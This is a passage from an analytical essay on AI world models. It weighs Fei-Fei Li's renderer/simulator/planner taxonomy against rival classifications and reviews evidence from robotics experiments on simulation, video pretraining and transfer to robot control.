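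1. The user supplies one or more photographs. Each has a camera pose, which places it at a position in 3D space.
2. The user specifies the pose of the view to be made.
3. The network starts from noise and removes it by rectified flow, consulting the photographs and their positions.
4. The finished view joins the sequence, and later views have to be consistent with it.

The same procedure can generate a depth map instead of an image. A pixel's position gives a direction and the depth map gives a distance, which together locate a point in space. Atlas combines the points from several views into a cloud, fills in the gaps and converts the result into Gaussian splats. It can therefore act as a renderer when generating images and supply a simulator's geometry when generating depth maps. World Labs also says its models help robots plan, but Atlas's data types don't include robot movements, so it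 is not a planner in Li's sense.

The photographs only partly determine the scene. In one demonstration, Atlas generated an aerial view from a ground-level photograph of a garden. It reproduced the garden correctly but invented the surroundings. A second photograph determined how the cottage next to the garden looked, and a third did the same for the main house. World Labs says two or three images are usually enough for a faithful reconstruction, and Atlas can use more than a hundred. The monograph *Physical AI* distinguishes three things such a system may do: reconstruct what the cameras saw, complete what they did not see, and predict how the scene would respond to an intervention. It notes that completion, such as creating a plausible hidden room, provides no evidence about the real place.

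In the first of World Labs' two published tests, the camera-path comparison, Atlas received coordinates, while the five rival video models received only a description in standard film terms. Each trial had one to three camera movements, such as a pan or a crane shot, and Atlas's lead grew as the paths became more complicated. We would expect this, since a long path is harder to describe in words than a single pan. World Labs notes that better prompts might have helped some of the competitors.

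The second test, of 3D reconstruction, is more relevant to simulation. It is also fairer, because Atlas and the five specialised models all received the same images and camera poses. Atlas's average error was 2.5 per cent, or about 10 centimetres at a distance of 4 metres. That may not matter for a robot planning a route across a hall, but it would make a gripper miss a cup. Atlas's error was 0.65 per cent on a collection of indoor scenes and 6.0 per cent on KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. The best of the other models did almost as well on KITTI, with 6.02 per cent.

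Neither test measured how objects move or respond to force. World Labs shows examples of Atlas helping to build simulations of moving objects, but it published no error rates for them. *Physical AI* cautions that the available descriptions of Marble and Atlas come from their developer and don't establish that either can predict contact between arbitrary objects. SiliconANGLE's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs debuts Atlas* (2026) says the real test will come when more users can try to reproduce the company's results, since only selected partners had access at first. On the published evidence, Atlas is a renderer that also outputs measurable geometry, which puts it closer to a simulator than Marble by an unknown amount.

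### Outputs and what lies behind them

Cosmos 3 and Atlas both support the Shanghai team's main objection that Li's division classifies ways of reading out an internal representation but doesn't specify what that representation is or how to build it. The same internal model might produce pixels, states or actions, depending on what a user requests.

A small example shows what the division leaves out. Suppose a robot reaches for a cup either from above or from the side, and the next image shows the cup either in the gripper or still on the table. A network has learned these probabilities:

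| | Cup in the gripper | Cup on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Reach from above | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Reach from the side | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Given no action, the network would generate a picture of a successful grasp 75 times in 100. Given a reach from above, the probability of generating a success would be 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90, compared with 0.60 for a reach from the side. Given a picture of a successful grasp, the network should infer a reach from above with probability 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.60. A program for picking up the cup can compare 0.90 with 0.60 and reach from above. The same four numbers support several of the settings in the Cosmos 3 table.

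Another network might have learned only that grasps succeed 75 per cent of the time. It would generate the same mixture of pictures, so the label "renderer" would fit both networks, but nobody could use this one to choose an action. The label also doesn't show whether a network stores its knowledge as pixel patterns, an abstract code or a 3D scene.

The Shanghai team defines a world model by its representation, as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from state to state, built with limited computing resources. In the team's view, good compression keeps the causes and physical properties that matter and discards incidental details of lighting, texture and camera angle. This definition is more specific than Li's about what a world model contains, but it doesn't specify how much to keep.

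*Physical AI* supplies a criterion. Let h be everything an agent has observed and done so far, z the compressed state, and A a planned series of actions. The compression is good enough if

P(y given h, A) ≈ P(y given z, A)

for every question y that the model is supposed to answer. Take a closed drawer that may be latched. The two possibilities look the same in a photograph, but an earlier failed pull is evidence of a latch. A state that forgets the pull gives the wrong probability that the drawer will open next time, so it fails the criterion. It can safely forget the wood grain, unless somebody later asks for a picture of the drawer.

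This criterion also weakens the objection. Whether a representation is good enough depends on the questions it will be used to answer, so its designer must first decide whether users will want images, states or actions. Li's division lists the main kinds of question, though it doesn't cover how to build the representation.

### A second axis

The Shanghai team's remedy is to keep Li's three functions and add a second axis for how a system represents the world. Its three options are:

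- **Observations.** The model predicts images, video or other sensor data directly. It can learn from vast amounts of internet video, and people can inspect the result. But generation is expensive, and errors build up in long sequences.
- **Latent states.** The model predicts a compact internal code. Planning is cheap because it can try many futures without drawing them. But the code may lose an important detail, and people can't easily see that this has happened.
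- **3D or other explicit structure.** The model works with shapes, objects or physical quantities. This keeps views consistent and makes distances measurable. But such models need more specialised training data and have difficulty with scenes that change.

The grid arranges some of the team's examples, with Cosmos 3 split up by setting.

| | Observations | Latent states | Explicit structure |
|---|---|---|---|
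| Renderer | Sora, Seedance, Genie 3 | | Marble's splats |
| Simulator | Cosmos 3, when given actions | JEPA family, Dreamer's predictions | GraphCast; Marble's collision meshes, for shape only |
| Planner | Cosmos 3, as a policy | V-JEPA 2-AC, VLA-JEPA, Dreamer's controller | WAMs that plan through the 3D motion of points |

Most video generators also compress their data into a code before processing it, so the word "latent" can mislead here. *Physical AI* assigns each system to a column by the purpose of its code. A video generator's code is meant to be turned back into pictures, whereas a JEPA model learns to predict the code itself. A latent model with an added image decoder could fill the empty cell.

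The second axis shows a disagreement that Li's division hides. LeCun argues that predicting pixels wastes a network's capacity on details that don't matter, which is why JEPA models avoid it. The Shanghai team agrees that perfect pictures shouldn't be the ultimate goal but values reconstruction as a way to find out what a compressed state has lost. *Physical AI* cites evidence for each side. MuZero, a game-playing system, learned to plan without reconstructing what it saw. In experiments with DIAMOND, which generates the images of Atari games, visual detail affected how well an agent learned to play. Even two axes are too coarse to separate Dreamer from the JEPA family, although only Dreamer reconstructs images during training.

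*Physical AI*, published in October 2026, keeps the grid, but it comes from the same laboratory team, so it is not independent support. It adds useful qualifications, including that a system's position in the grid does not rank its performance and that planning may depend on an additional component. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, can plan only when a search procedure compares its predictions with a goal.

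The monograph also compares systems by what they keep in their state, what they learned to predict, which interventions they accept and which parts run once deployed. The last criterion matters for InternVLA-A1.5, a robot model whose developers used a video model to teach it about the future, then removed the video branch for deployment. Li's division classifies it only by its deployed role as a planner, although its training resembles a renderer's.

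### What each classification is good for

Li could reply to the Shanghai team that her taxonomy is meant to classify systems by function, not design. She calls it functional and the distinction "useful in practice", and says the categories are not fundamentally separate. In her interview with Stanford HAI, she justified the categories by saying that a system's requirements depend on "what the system actually does". The Shanghai team largely accepts this point and calls the two schemes complementary.

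The reply answers the complaint that Li doesn't explain how to build a world model, but a second axis can't settle the disputes over Marble and Genie 3, which are about function. Everyone involved knows that Marble produces splats and meshes and that Genie 3 produces frames. They disagree about whether geometry without motion is enough for a simulator, and whether a system that responds to actions must also output a readable state. Li's definition could settle both questions if it specified which actions a simulator must accept and which properties of the world it must report.

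For someone choosing a product, Li's three kinds are still the best starting point. A film-maker who needs pictures and an engineer who needs measurements can rule out most unsuitable systems without knowing how they work. The grid is more useful to researchers, because a system's representation is a clue to how it is likely to fail. Long videos drift, latent codes lose details, and 3D scenes tend to be static. The eight capabilities of Wang and colleagues suit a robotics team that wants to replace a conventional simulator, because they are based on what such simulators already provide.

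None of these classifications shows how far a user can trust a particular answer. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) criticizes Li's division for this on behalf of engineers who need simplified but reliable models of one specific physical system. Its own definition classifies models by what they guarantee. The model it calls for would combine Li's simulator and planner, but none of her categories includes "the model knowing when it is wrong". The paper attributes the omission to the systems themselves, which lack such checks. For example, Atlas's aerial view of the garden shows the reconstructed garden and its invented surroundings in the same image, and an engineer measuring something in it would need to know which parts were invented.

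## Li's claim that simulators matter most

Li considers simulators the most consequential of the three kinds, although she says they get the least public attention. Renderers are further along commercially and planners attract more excitement, but she calls simulation "the linchpin". Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. How a world looks and what an action does to it both follow from the world's geometry, physics and dynamics. A model that masters simulation can therefore supply pictures for people and predictions for robots.
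2. A model that masters only rendering or only planning can't do this.
3. Simulation is therefore the most consequential of the three.

Li also makes an economic case, citing NVIDIA's estimate that Omniverse, its simulation platform, could serve a market worth more than a trillion dollars in factories, warehouses, supply chains and digital copies of real sites. The estimate is weak evidence that simulators matter more than renderers or planners, because it comes from the seller and counts everything that potential customers might spend.

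### From simulation to pictures and actions

The first premise is nearly right about images. Graphics programs have drawn images from 3D scenes for decades, but they need colours, materials, lights and a camera as well as shapes and motion. In a POMDP, this extra information belongs to the observation model, not the transition model. For example, a physics engine can calculate how a cup slides without storing its colour.

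A robot also needs the observation model to start a simulation, because it has to work out from camera images where everything is. The belief update in the first section uses both models for this reason. Although images depend on the state, a robot has to know how states look to infer the state from them, so neither model is more fundamental than the other.

A simulator can predict what each action would do, but something else has to choose between them. In the experiments by Alrasheed and colleagues, a planner with perfect predictions still missed most distant targets because it scored its options badly, and better simulation would not have fixed its scoring. Li says only that the consequences of actions follow from simulation, which is true, and a planner does need those consequences.

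### From pictures and actions back to the state

The first section's cup example seems to support the second premise. A renderer that shows an upright cup 69 times in 100 could match the images without establishing how often the cup stays up. But anyone who knows the camera's error rates can work backwards. If p is the probability that the cup stands, then

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.69

which gives p = 0.70, the simulator's output.

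With longer clips, the error rates don't even need to be known in advance. Suppose the camera takes three photographs of the cup with independent errors. The probability that the first looks upright is 0.69, that the first two do is 0.58, and that all three do is 0.51. These three numbers determine p and the two error rates, except for which state is called "standing" and which "fallen". A renderer that got all such sequences right would contain the information that Li expects from a simulator. It would lack only properties that never affect a picture, such as the mass of a cup that nobody moves.

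A similar argument applies to planners. A planner that could reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals would have to predict the effects of its actions, as the earlier grasping example showed.

Current systems are far from this. Generated videos rarely show the correct effect of a change in mass, and some VLAs ignore their instructions. The second premise therefore describes today's renderers and planners fairly but is doubtful in principle. It also compares an ideal simulator with existing renderers and planners. Today's simulators have serious limits too. Engineers need weeks to build a detailed scene by hand, and the drawers in a scene generated by Marble don't open.

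Li concedes part of this in the same essay, where World Labs notes that several robotics laboratories have used a pretrained video renderer as the basis for predicting the world and the action together, "at least conceptually". A model trained only to render can evidently provide much of what a planner needs, although it requires further training on actions.

### LeCun's case for predicting less

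LeCun objects to modelling the world in detail at all. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he gives the example of something about to fall in a direction nobody can predict. A system that has to predict every pixel of the next frame must predict such accidental details even though they don't matter, so, he says, "you try to train it to do something that's impossible".

Suppose 100 numbers describe the next frame, and all of them vary equally. Three describe a cup, which a network could learn to predict exactly. The other 97 describe leaves moving in the wind outside the window, which it can't predict. Learning everything about the cup would reduce the total squared error by only 3 per cent, so training hardly rewards predicting the cup, the only part of the frame a robot needs. A JEPA avoids this problem by predicting an abstract representation of the next frame, and training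 can remove the leaves from that representation.

A video generator that uses diffusion doesn't have to predict the leaves exactly, because it produces one plausible arrangement of them. But it still uses much of its capacity on leaves.

LeCun's objection is stronger against renderers than against simulators. A physics engine describes a rigid cup by its position, orientation and motion, and ignores the leaves unless someone adds them. Li and LeCun therefore agree that pixels are the wrong level for a robot to reason at. But his objection does apply to Li's definition of state, which includes every object and every property. No program could simulate a kitchen in that much detail, and a robot would not need it to.

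LeCun and Manyika (2026) give an example from fluid dynamics, where the full equations are often too complex to solve quickly. An engineer may need only the lift and drag on a wing, and a neural network can learn to predict these at a coarse scale without computing every eddy. Li could accept this example, since lift and drag are physical quantities that people and programs can use. By her definition, a network that predicts them reliably is a coarse simulator.

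The remaining disagreement is about whether people choose variables they can read, as in an engineer's simulator, or the network learns them, as in a JEPA. World Labs argues that a team can reuse an explicit simulation of a task for different robots and controllers. Learned variables may suit a particular task better, but they are much harder to reuse in this way.

Latent planners are improving quickly. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a JEPA that learns to predict the next latent state and to generate actions at the same time. It also constrains the latent states to follow a bell-shaped distribution. Without a constraint like this, a network could make its predictions trivially correct by encoding every image as the same numbers. The trained model can act directly or propose several actions and compare their predicted results.

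When planning from images, LeWAM had a success rate of 89.7 per cent on contact-heavy tasks, compared with 28.6 per cent for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2 per cent on long tasks, compared with 10.9 per cent. It also planned 32 times faster than they did. On physical robots, it was competitive with established methods of imitating demonstrations. These results show that a robot can plan through contact without a readable state, but they don't include a comparison with planning in an explicit simulator.

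LeCun's position thus challenges Li's demand for an explicit state much more than it challenges the idea that predicting consequences comes first. The Shanghai team counts latent models as simulators, and by that definition LeCun is defending a version of Li's claim.

### Planners that learn without a separate simulator

World action models such as DreamZero are a more direct counterexample. DreamZero learned from internet video and about 500 hours of real demonstrations, and it controls a robot without using a simulator. In the Stanford brief that Li co-wrote, Zhang and colleagues describe explicit simulation as one possible route to physically valid models among others, because world action models learn to plan directly from how scenes change on video. This is a weaker claim than the one in the essay a month earlier.

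A defender of Li could reply that a WAM simulates internally, since it predicts what will happen. But DreamZero's prediction is a video, which Li defines as a renderer's output. If predicting video counts as simulation, WAMs are no longer counterexamples to her claim, but her distinction between renderers and simulators fails.

A better reply is that robots need somewhere to practise, whatever is inside their planners. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (July 2026) takes this line. It says the main bottleneck is getting enough experience and testing for VLAs and WAMs, more than the design of the networks. On this account, the simulator is central because agents can act, learn and be evaluated in it. The June essay also mentioned training grounds, but its main argument was that both pictures and actions derive from simulation. The July argument assumes neither, and experiments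 can test it.

Training on real robots instead of in a simulator avoids the sim-to-real gap, and most VLAs learn largely from real-robot demonstrations. But these demonstrations are expensive to collect, because someone has to operate the robot, put the objects back after each attempt and repair whatever breaks. The Stanford brief calls recordings labelled with actions the scarcest input for world models, since developers can't collect them from the web. A simulator can restart instantly, provide exact contact forces and show what would have happened after a different action.

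Engineers have long used simulation to develop other machines. World Labs mentions aircraft, rockets, drones and walking robots, as well as driverless cars, whose developers combine simulated and real driving. These examples show that simulation is useful, but most relied on simulators that engineers wrote by hand. They are weaker evidence about generated simulators, or about robots that handle soft and slippery objects.

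### World Labs' robot tests

World Labs describes its July results as a test of the linchpin argument. They came from the team of SceniX, the robotics company it had bought a week earlier. The team's method goes from a real task to a simulation and back:

1. The team records the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task.
2. Its software reconstructs the task as an interactive simulation.
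3. The team plays the same sequence of movements in the simulation and on the real robot, and compares how the objects respond.
4. It varies the lighting, clutter, object positions, physical properties and camera angle to produce thousands of versions of the task.
5. A planner trains on these versions and then controls the real robot.

World Labs reports that planners trained in this way, "with zero real-world training data", ran for an hour without human intervention on each of five tasks:

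- routing a power cord around a refrigerator with two arms;
- routing a cable, plugging it in and unplugging it;
- moving test tubes into tight holders;
- picking single markers out of a pile;
- picking single pencils out of a dense pile.

The phrase "zero real-world training data" applies only to the planners' own training. The simulations contain a lot of real-world information, including recorded demonstrations, and the team had to collect it for each task.

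An hour is much longer than a typical robot video, so these runs partly address Li's June complaint about short demonstrations. World Labs doesn't give the number of attempts. If each attempt took 30 seconds, an hour without failure would mean 120 successes, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5 per cent. That would be good for a robot handling cables. But each planner did one job that the team had reconstructed in advance, so the runs don't show that a robot could work in a kitchen it had never seen.

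The other experiment tested whether simulation can predict which planners will work. A two-armed ALOHA robot had to pick up a cube, pass it from one hand to the other and put it down. The team compared several types of planner and several checkpoints, which are versions saved at different stages of training. They tested each version in 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones. Half of each set used cube positions from the range covered in training, and the rest used positions outside it.

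World Labs reports that the planners that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot, and that they failed in similar areas of the table in both settings. The company argues that a simulation is useful if it leads to the same decisions as real tests, and doesn't claim that the success rates matched exactly. This standard is sensible for a developer who only has time to test five of fifty checkpoints on a real robot.

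The number of real trials limits how finely this experiment can check the ranking. With 50 trials and a true success rate near 50 per cent, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. For the difference between two planners it is 10 points. Real trials would therefore put planners with true success rates of 50 and 70 per cent in the right order about 98 times in 100, but planners with rates of 50 and 55 per cent only about 7 times in 10. To make a difference of 5 points twice as large as its standard error, the team would need about 800 real trials of each planner.

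So the experiment can show that simulation separates good planners from bad ones, which is already valuable, but not that it correctly ranks planners of similar quality. The match in where the planners failed is also useful evidence, because a simulator with the wrong physics would be unlikely to produce it by luck.

None of this evidence compares simulation with the alternatives. The team did not train the same planners on real data that cost as much to collect, or test a latent model on the same tasks. The results show that simulation can be a main source of training for some difficult tasks, but World Labs would need such a comparison to show that it matters most.

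### SimFoundry: simulated, real and mixed data

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this comparison. Li co-wrote the paper, which is mainly from NVIDIA. SimFoundry turns a single video of a tabletop into a simulation. It separates the objects one at a time, generates a 3D shape for each and identifies which parts can move, such as drawers. A vision-language model then estimates each object's mass and friction from its appearance. Finally, a physics engine separates any overlapping shapes, and the scene is ready for a robot simulator. Each object takes about five minutes.

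The friction estimates are a possible weakness, because a small error can determine whether a simulated cup slides or tips over. Training on varied simulations can make a planner less dependent on these estimates.

For three tasks, the researchers trained planners on simulated demonstrations, a small number of real ones, or both, and then tested the planners on a real robot arm. The table shows the success rates in per cent, taken from Ranawaka and colleagues' project page.

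| Task | Weaker single source | Stronger single source | Both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking dishes | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Storing a marker | 24 | 60 | 92 |
| Throwing away trash | 20 | 56 | 92 |

It's not entirely clear from the page's chart and the paper's text whether simulated or real data worked better alone. The text suggests simulated data did, since it reports that planners trained on it reached 100 per cent at stacking dishes and attributes the rise from 60 to 92 to adding real data. Either way, mixing the two gave much better results on the two harder tasks, which counts against treating either source as sufficient. The comparison also used plentiful simulated data and scarce real data, which is realistic but doesn't show which helps more per demonstration.

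The planners on this robot arm also drew on real data, because they started from π0.5, a VLA already trained on data from real robots. For a different robot with two arms, the researchers trained a simple planner from scratch on only simulated data, and it put a pot on a stove in 99 per cent of real trials. Simulation alone can therefore be enough for some tasks.

A larger experiment tested how far the benefit extends. The researchers reconstructed one cluttered scene and generated simulated demonstrations of 13 tasks in it. They trained two versions of π0.5 on these demonstrations: the base model, and one with additional training on DROID, a large collection of real recordings from the same type of arm. Seven other tasks had no demonstrations. The table again gives success rates in per cent.

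| Test | DROID version, no simulated training | Base model, simulated training | DROID version, simulated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 trained tasks, in simulation | 30 | 51 | 61 |
| 13 trained tasks, real robot | 28 | 45 | 46 |
| 7 new tasks, in simulation | 37 | 45 | 33 |
| 7 new tasks, real robot | 26 | 29 | 26 |

Simulated training helped a lot with the tasks it covered, but it did not improve the DROID version on new tasks. The base model, which according to the project page had managed none of the new tasks, reached 29 per cent on them after simulated training, about the same as the version trained on real DROID recordings. This is impressive, given that nobody had to perform the demonstrations on a real robot. But the simulated demonstrations came from a copy of the scene, whereas the DROID recordings came from many other places.

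Variety in the simulation also mattered. A planner that had practised storing the marker only in an exact copy of the scene never succeeded in rearranged versions of it. After practising in varied layouts, it succeeded 16 per cent of the time. For the pot task, practising with differently shaped objects raised success with unfamiliar pots by 50 points.

SimFoundry also supports World Labs' finding that simulation can rank planners. Across seven tasks and five types of planner, including DreamZero, the average correlation between simulated and real success was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. An earlier system, PolaRiS, scored more than 0.59 lower on the same test when the planners hadn't been trained in its simulations. Developers therefore can't assume that every simulator will track real success this closely.

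Simulated results can correlate highly with real ones and still be misleading. In one example on the project page, DreamZero succeeded in 28 per cent of simulated trials and 16 per cent of real ones. In the 13-task experiment, the two planners with simulated training differed by 10 points in simulation but only 1 point on the real robot. A developer who relied on the simulation would have chosen the better planner but greatly overestimated its advantage.

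Together with World Labs' results, these experiments are good evidence that simulators are useful for training and testing robots. They give less support to Li's original argument, because a tool can be extremely useful without being the source of everything else. They also don't show whether simulators matter more than real demonstrations, since robots did best with both.

### World Labs' commercial position

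World Labs was already selling Marble when it published the essay, so it had a stake in the claim. In February, World Labs (2026) announced $1 billion in new funding from investors including AMD, NVIDIA and the design-software company Autodesk. In July it bought SceniX and gained a system for training and testing robots, which it is promoting to robotics companies. Developers have been able to use Atlas in their own software since 12 November, according to World Labs' *Research & Insights*.

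World Labs announced on 28 September that it was joining AMD. The two companies had worked together since 2025 on running World Labs' models on AMD chips. AMD has now completed the purchase, and Li has become its chief scientist, reporting to its chief executive, Lisa Su (Evertiq, *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs*, 2026). AMD would benefit if robot developers came to depend on simulation, because generating worlds and training planners in them takes a lot of computing.

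NVIDIA has similar interests. It sells chips and simulation software, it had invested in World Labs before AMD bought the company, and it is the main institution behind SimFoundry. Because Li co-wrote SimFoundry, the two sets of robot results are not independent. LeCun has a stake on the other side of the argument, having launched AMI Labs in March 2026. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) lists AMI Labs with World Labs among the well-funded companies betting on world models.

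## Whether rendering, simulating and planning are one ability

Li also claims that the three kinds of world model are merging into one. She argues that a model that understands how a cup sits on a table, including its shape, material and response to force, should be able to draw it from any angle, simulate a push and plan how a hand would pick it up. In the essay, World Labs calls the knowledge behind the three tasks "largely the same" and expects one model to switch between pictures, physical structure and actions as needed.

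The words "truly understands" make this hard to refute. If a video model draws the cup perfectly but can't plan a grasp, Li can reply that it never truly understood the cup. The argument is easier to test as three separate claims:

1. **Overlap.** The three tasks require much of the same knowledge.
2. **Transfer.** Training a network on one task makes it better at another.
3. **Unification.** One network will eventually do all three tasks at least as well as separate networks.

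Two tasks can require the same knowledge without training on one helping with the other, because a network may store that knowledge in a form that is useful for only one of them. Even when training on one task does help with another, developers can use that to build a better separate model for each task instead of one model that does both.

The overlap is real but uneven, as a list of facts about the cup shows.

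| Fact | Drawing the cup | Predicting a push | Picking it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and position | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Colour and lighting | Needed | Not needed | Needed only to find the cup |
| Mass and friction | Needed only if something moves | Needed | Needed |
| What the user wants done | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

It is fair to call simulating and planning "largely the same." The description fits rendering less well when the output is a still picture, but rendering overlaps more with the other two when it has to show objects responding to force.

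### From predicting video to controlling robots

Most experiments on transfer test whether a network that has learned to generate video becomes a better robot controller. Good comparisons are recent. *Rho* (2026), which describes a robot model, cites the small number of controlled comparisons as one reason for starting from a vision-language model instead of a video generator.

In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran one of these comparisons. They took Wan2.2, a pretrained video generator, attached a smaller network that outputs actions, and trained four versions on the same robot demonstrations. Three versions also learned to predict the video that followed each moment. When controlling the robot, one of these generated video and actions together, another generated the video first and then the actions, and the third generated only actions. The fourth version never learned to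 predict the robot videos. The table shows success rates in per cent on LIBERO and on RoboTwin, a simulated test with 50 tasks for two-armed robots.

| Predicts video in training | Generates video in use | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Together with the actions | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Yes | Before the actions | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Yes | No | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| No | No | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Learning to predict video clearly helped, but generating it during use made little difference. The benefit was larger on a real robot folding towels, where the version without video prediction succeeded only 10 per cent of the time. The best system at this task was still π0.5, a VLA with earlier training on robot data.

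All four versions started from Wan2.2, so this comparison doesn't measure the value of the original video training. Yonghao Yu, Runyi Li and colleagues tested that in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) by replacing Wan2.2's trained weights with random ones. Success on LIBERO fell from about 97.5 per cent to 84 or 71, depending on what else the network had to predict. In *SpatialVAM* (2026), another robot controller built on a video generator had a success rate of only 4.6 per cent without its pretrained weights. That figure may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers apparently kept a training method that adjusts only a small part of the network, and a mostly random network can't learn much that way.

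Video training also reduces the amount of robot data and training time a controller needs. The controller in *Surgical WAM* (2026) reached its best success rate with video training, 86 per cent, after 80,000 training steps, compared with a best of 79 per cent after 160,000 steps without it.

These results are good evidence that something transfers from renderers to planners, but it may not be the ability to generate images. Yu and colleagues also replaced the task of generating future images with an easier one. A frozen network encoded the recorded future image, and the controller had to predict this encoding from the present image. They removed the predictor after training, so the controller never generated an image. The table shows success rates in per cent on 1,506 variants from LIBERO-Plus. Where they tried several kinds of encoding, the last column gives the best result.

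| Starting network | No prediction | Generating future images | Predicting a code of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2, a video generator | 46 | 55 | 65 |
| Ovis-U1, an image generator | 61 | 65 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5, a vision-language model | 77 | not tested | 81 |

Predicting the code worked better than generating images, which fits LeCun's argument against predicting pixels. The benefit came from predicting the future, because the controller based on Wan2.2 did no better than with no prediction when it had to predict a code of the present image instead.

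The vision-language model, which can't generate images, did about as well as the best image generator. The 1-point difference is within the margin of error, since each result has a standard error of about 1 point. The networks also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their earlier training. But it does show that a good planner doesn't have to start out as a renderer.

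### What kind of training transfers

Researchers have also tried starting from a prediction closer to a simulator's output. *FlowScope* (2026) describes a network that learned from clinical videos how points in a scene move in three dimensions, and then learned to control a surgical robot. The robot picked up a needle within three attempts in 90 per cent of trials, compared with 54 per cent for the same type of controller trained from scratch. Pretraining on recorded robot movements raised success only to 60 per cent, although these recordings had exactly the same format as the commands the robot needed. Learning how a scene moves evidently helped more than seeing additional examples of commands. But on a harder task, in which the robot had to pass the needle between its grippers, no system completed more than 14 per cent of trials.

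*X-World* (2026) reports a similar result for an ordinary video generator. The researchers first adapted the generator to robot videos, then trained it on actions from many robots before the final training on LIBERO. The action stage raised average success from 97.4 to 98.5 per cent when it followed the video stage, but lowered it from 92.1 to 89.5 per cent when they skipped the video stage. Learning about actions seems to help more once a network can predict how scenes change.

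Dropping video prediction from the final stage of X-World's training made almost no difference (98.3 per cent against 98.5), which seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. The results probably differ because X-World had already learned from robot videos in an earlier stage, which Fast-WAM lacked. A network apparently needs to learn how robot scenes change at some point in training, but not necessarily in the final stage.

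There is less evidence about transfer in the other direction, from acting to rendering. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that WorldVLA, which combines a policy and a world model in one network, improved at both tasks. But WorldVLA succeeded in only 25 per cent of LIBERO-Plus trials in the results Yu and colleagues list, so both the policy and the world model may have had a lot of room to improve. NVIDIA tested transfer more directly for *Cosmos 3*. Training on several action settings together made the model better at choosing actions and inferring past ones, but a version trained only to predict video from actions was slightly better at that prediction. On this evidence, planning gains more from joint training than rendering does.

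### When better-looking video doesn't help

If rendering and planning were one ability, the models that make the best videos should also be the most useful to robots. In *WorldArena*, Yu Shang, Zhuohang Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14 models, using simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. They scored each model's videos on 16 measures, from sharpness to the accuracy of the robot's path, and averaged these into one score. They then used some of the models for robot tasks. To turn a model into a planner, they added an inverse dynamics model.

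The video score agreed closely with human viewers' ratings, with a correlation of 0.83, but its correlation with success at planning was only 0.36. The second correlation is very uncertain because it comes from only six models. Its true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.9.

The planners' low success rates are stronger evidence. The best of them, WoW, adjusted a bottle in 20 per cent of trials and pressed a bell in 21 per cent, whereas π0.5 succeeded in 77 and 66 per cent.

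Individual measures show how far appearance and accuracy can diverge. In the table, higher is better and 1 is the maximum.

| Model | Follows | Image quality | Accuracy of the arm's path | Accuracy of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | Text | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Ctrl-World | Robot actions | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5, text version | Text | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5, action version | Robot actions | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

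Veo, Google's commercial video generator, made much better-looking videos than Ctrl-World, but its robot arms followed the recorded path far less accurately. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Ctrl-World receives the robot's movements, while a model that receives only the instruction "adjust the bottle" can't determine from it which of many possible paths the recorded robot took. The two versions of Cosmos-Predict differ in the same way. An accurate prediction of plain simulator footage also need not look beautiful. The table therefore shows that beauty is a poor guide to accuracy, but it doesn't prove that improving one worsens the other.

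Human viewers also rated Veo and another commercial generator, Wan 2.6, highest for physical correctness. People apparently struggle to separate how real a video looks from how correctly things move in it, so a developer who relies on their ratings may improve only the appearance.

Similarity to real data can also be misleading when the data are not pictures. *WorldArena 2.0* (Lei Jin, Zhuohang Li and colleagues, 2026) extended several video models to predict what a robot's touch sensors would register. On one standard measure, Genie Envisioner's predictions resembled the real readings more than Vidar's did (0.46 against 0.28). But the robot using Genie Envisioner never succeeded in inserting an HDMI plug, while the one using Vidar did so 70 per cent of the time. For such a task, predicting the exact moment of contact may matter more than overall resemblance.

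Video models that respond to actions can still do part of a simulator's job. Jin and colleagues trained robot controllers by reinforcement learning in seven learned world models, all of which output images, and then tested the controllers in the conventional simulator. The table shows success rates in per cent for the two best models.

| Where the controller practised | Pressing a bell | Adjusting a bottle |
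|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (demonstrations only) | 43.8 | 55.1 |
| WoVR, a learned world | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Ctrl-World, a learned world | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| The conventional simulator | 87.3 | 78.9 |

The better learned world gave 72 per cent of the conventional simulator's improvement on the first task and 66 per cent on the second. Part of the remaining gap could come from the rewards, since the controllers in the learned worlds practised with an estimated reward and the others practised with the true one. The conventional simulator also had an advantage because the final test took place in it. On a real robot, practice in these two learned worlds raised progress on lifting a bottle from 10 per cent to 25 and 30 per cent, though the study's physical tests had only 10 to 20 trials per condition.

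### One network or several

For the unification claim to hold, a single network must also avoid losing too much by dividing its attention. A small example shows when it loses. Suppose a network has only one adjustable number, w. Rendering works best at w = 1 and planning at w = 3, with errors of (w − 1)² and (w − 3)². Training on both minimises

(w − 1)² + (w − 3)²

The combined error is lowest at w = 2, where each task has an error of 1, although either task alone could have reached zero. Both errors could be zero if the tasks had the same best value of w, or if the network had a second number. A unified model therefore has higher error than separate models when its tasks conflict and it lacks the capacity to represent both.

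Several experiments have found such losses:

- *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) reports a conflict between predicting the motion of other road users and planning a car's own motion, when both share one small encoder.
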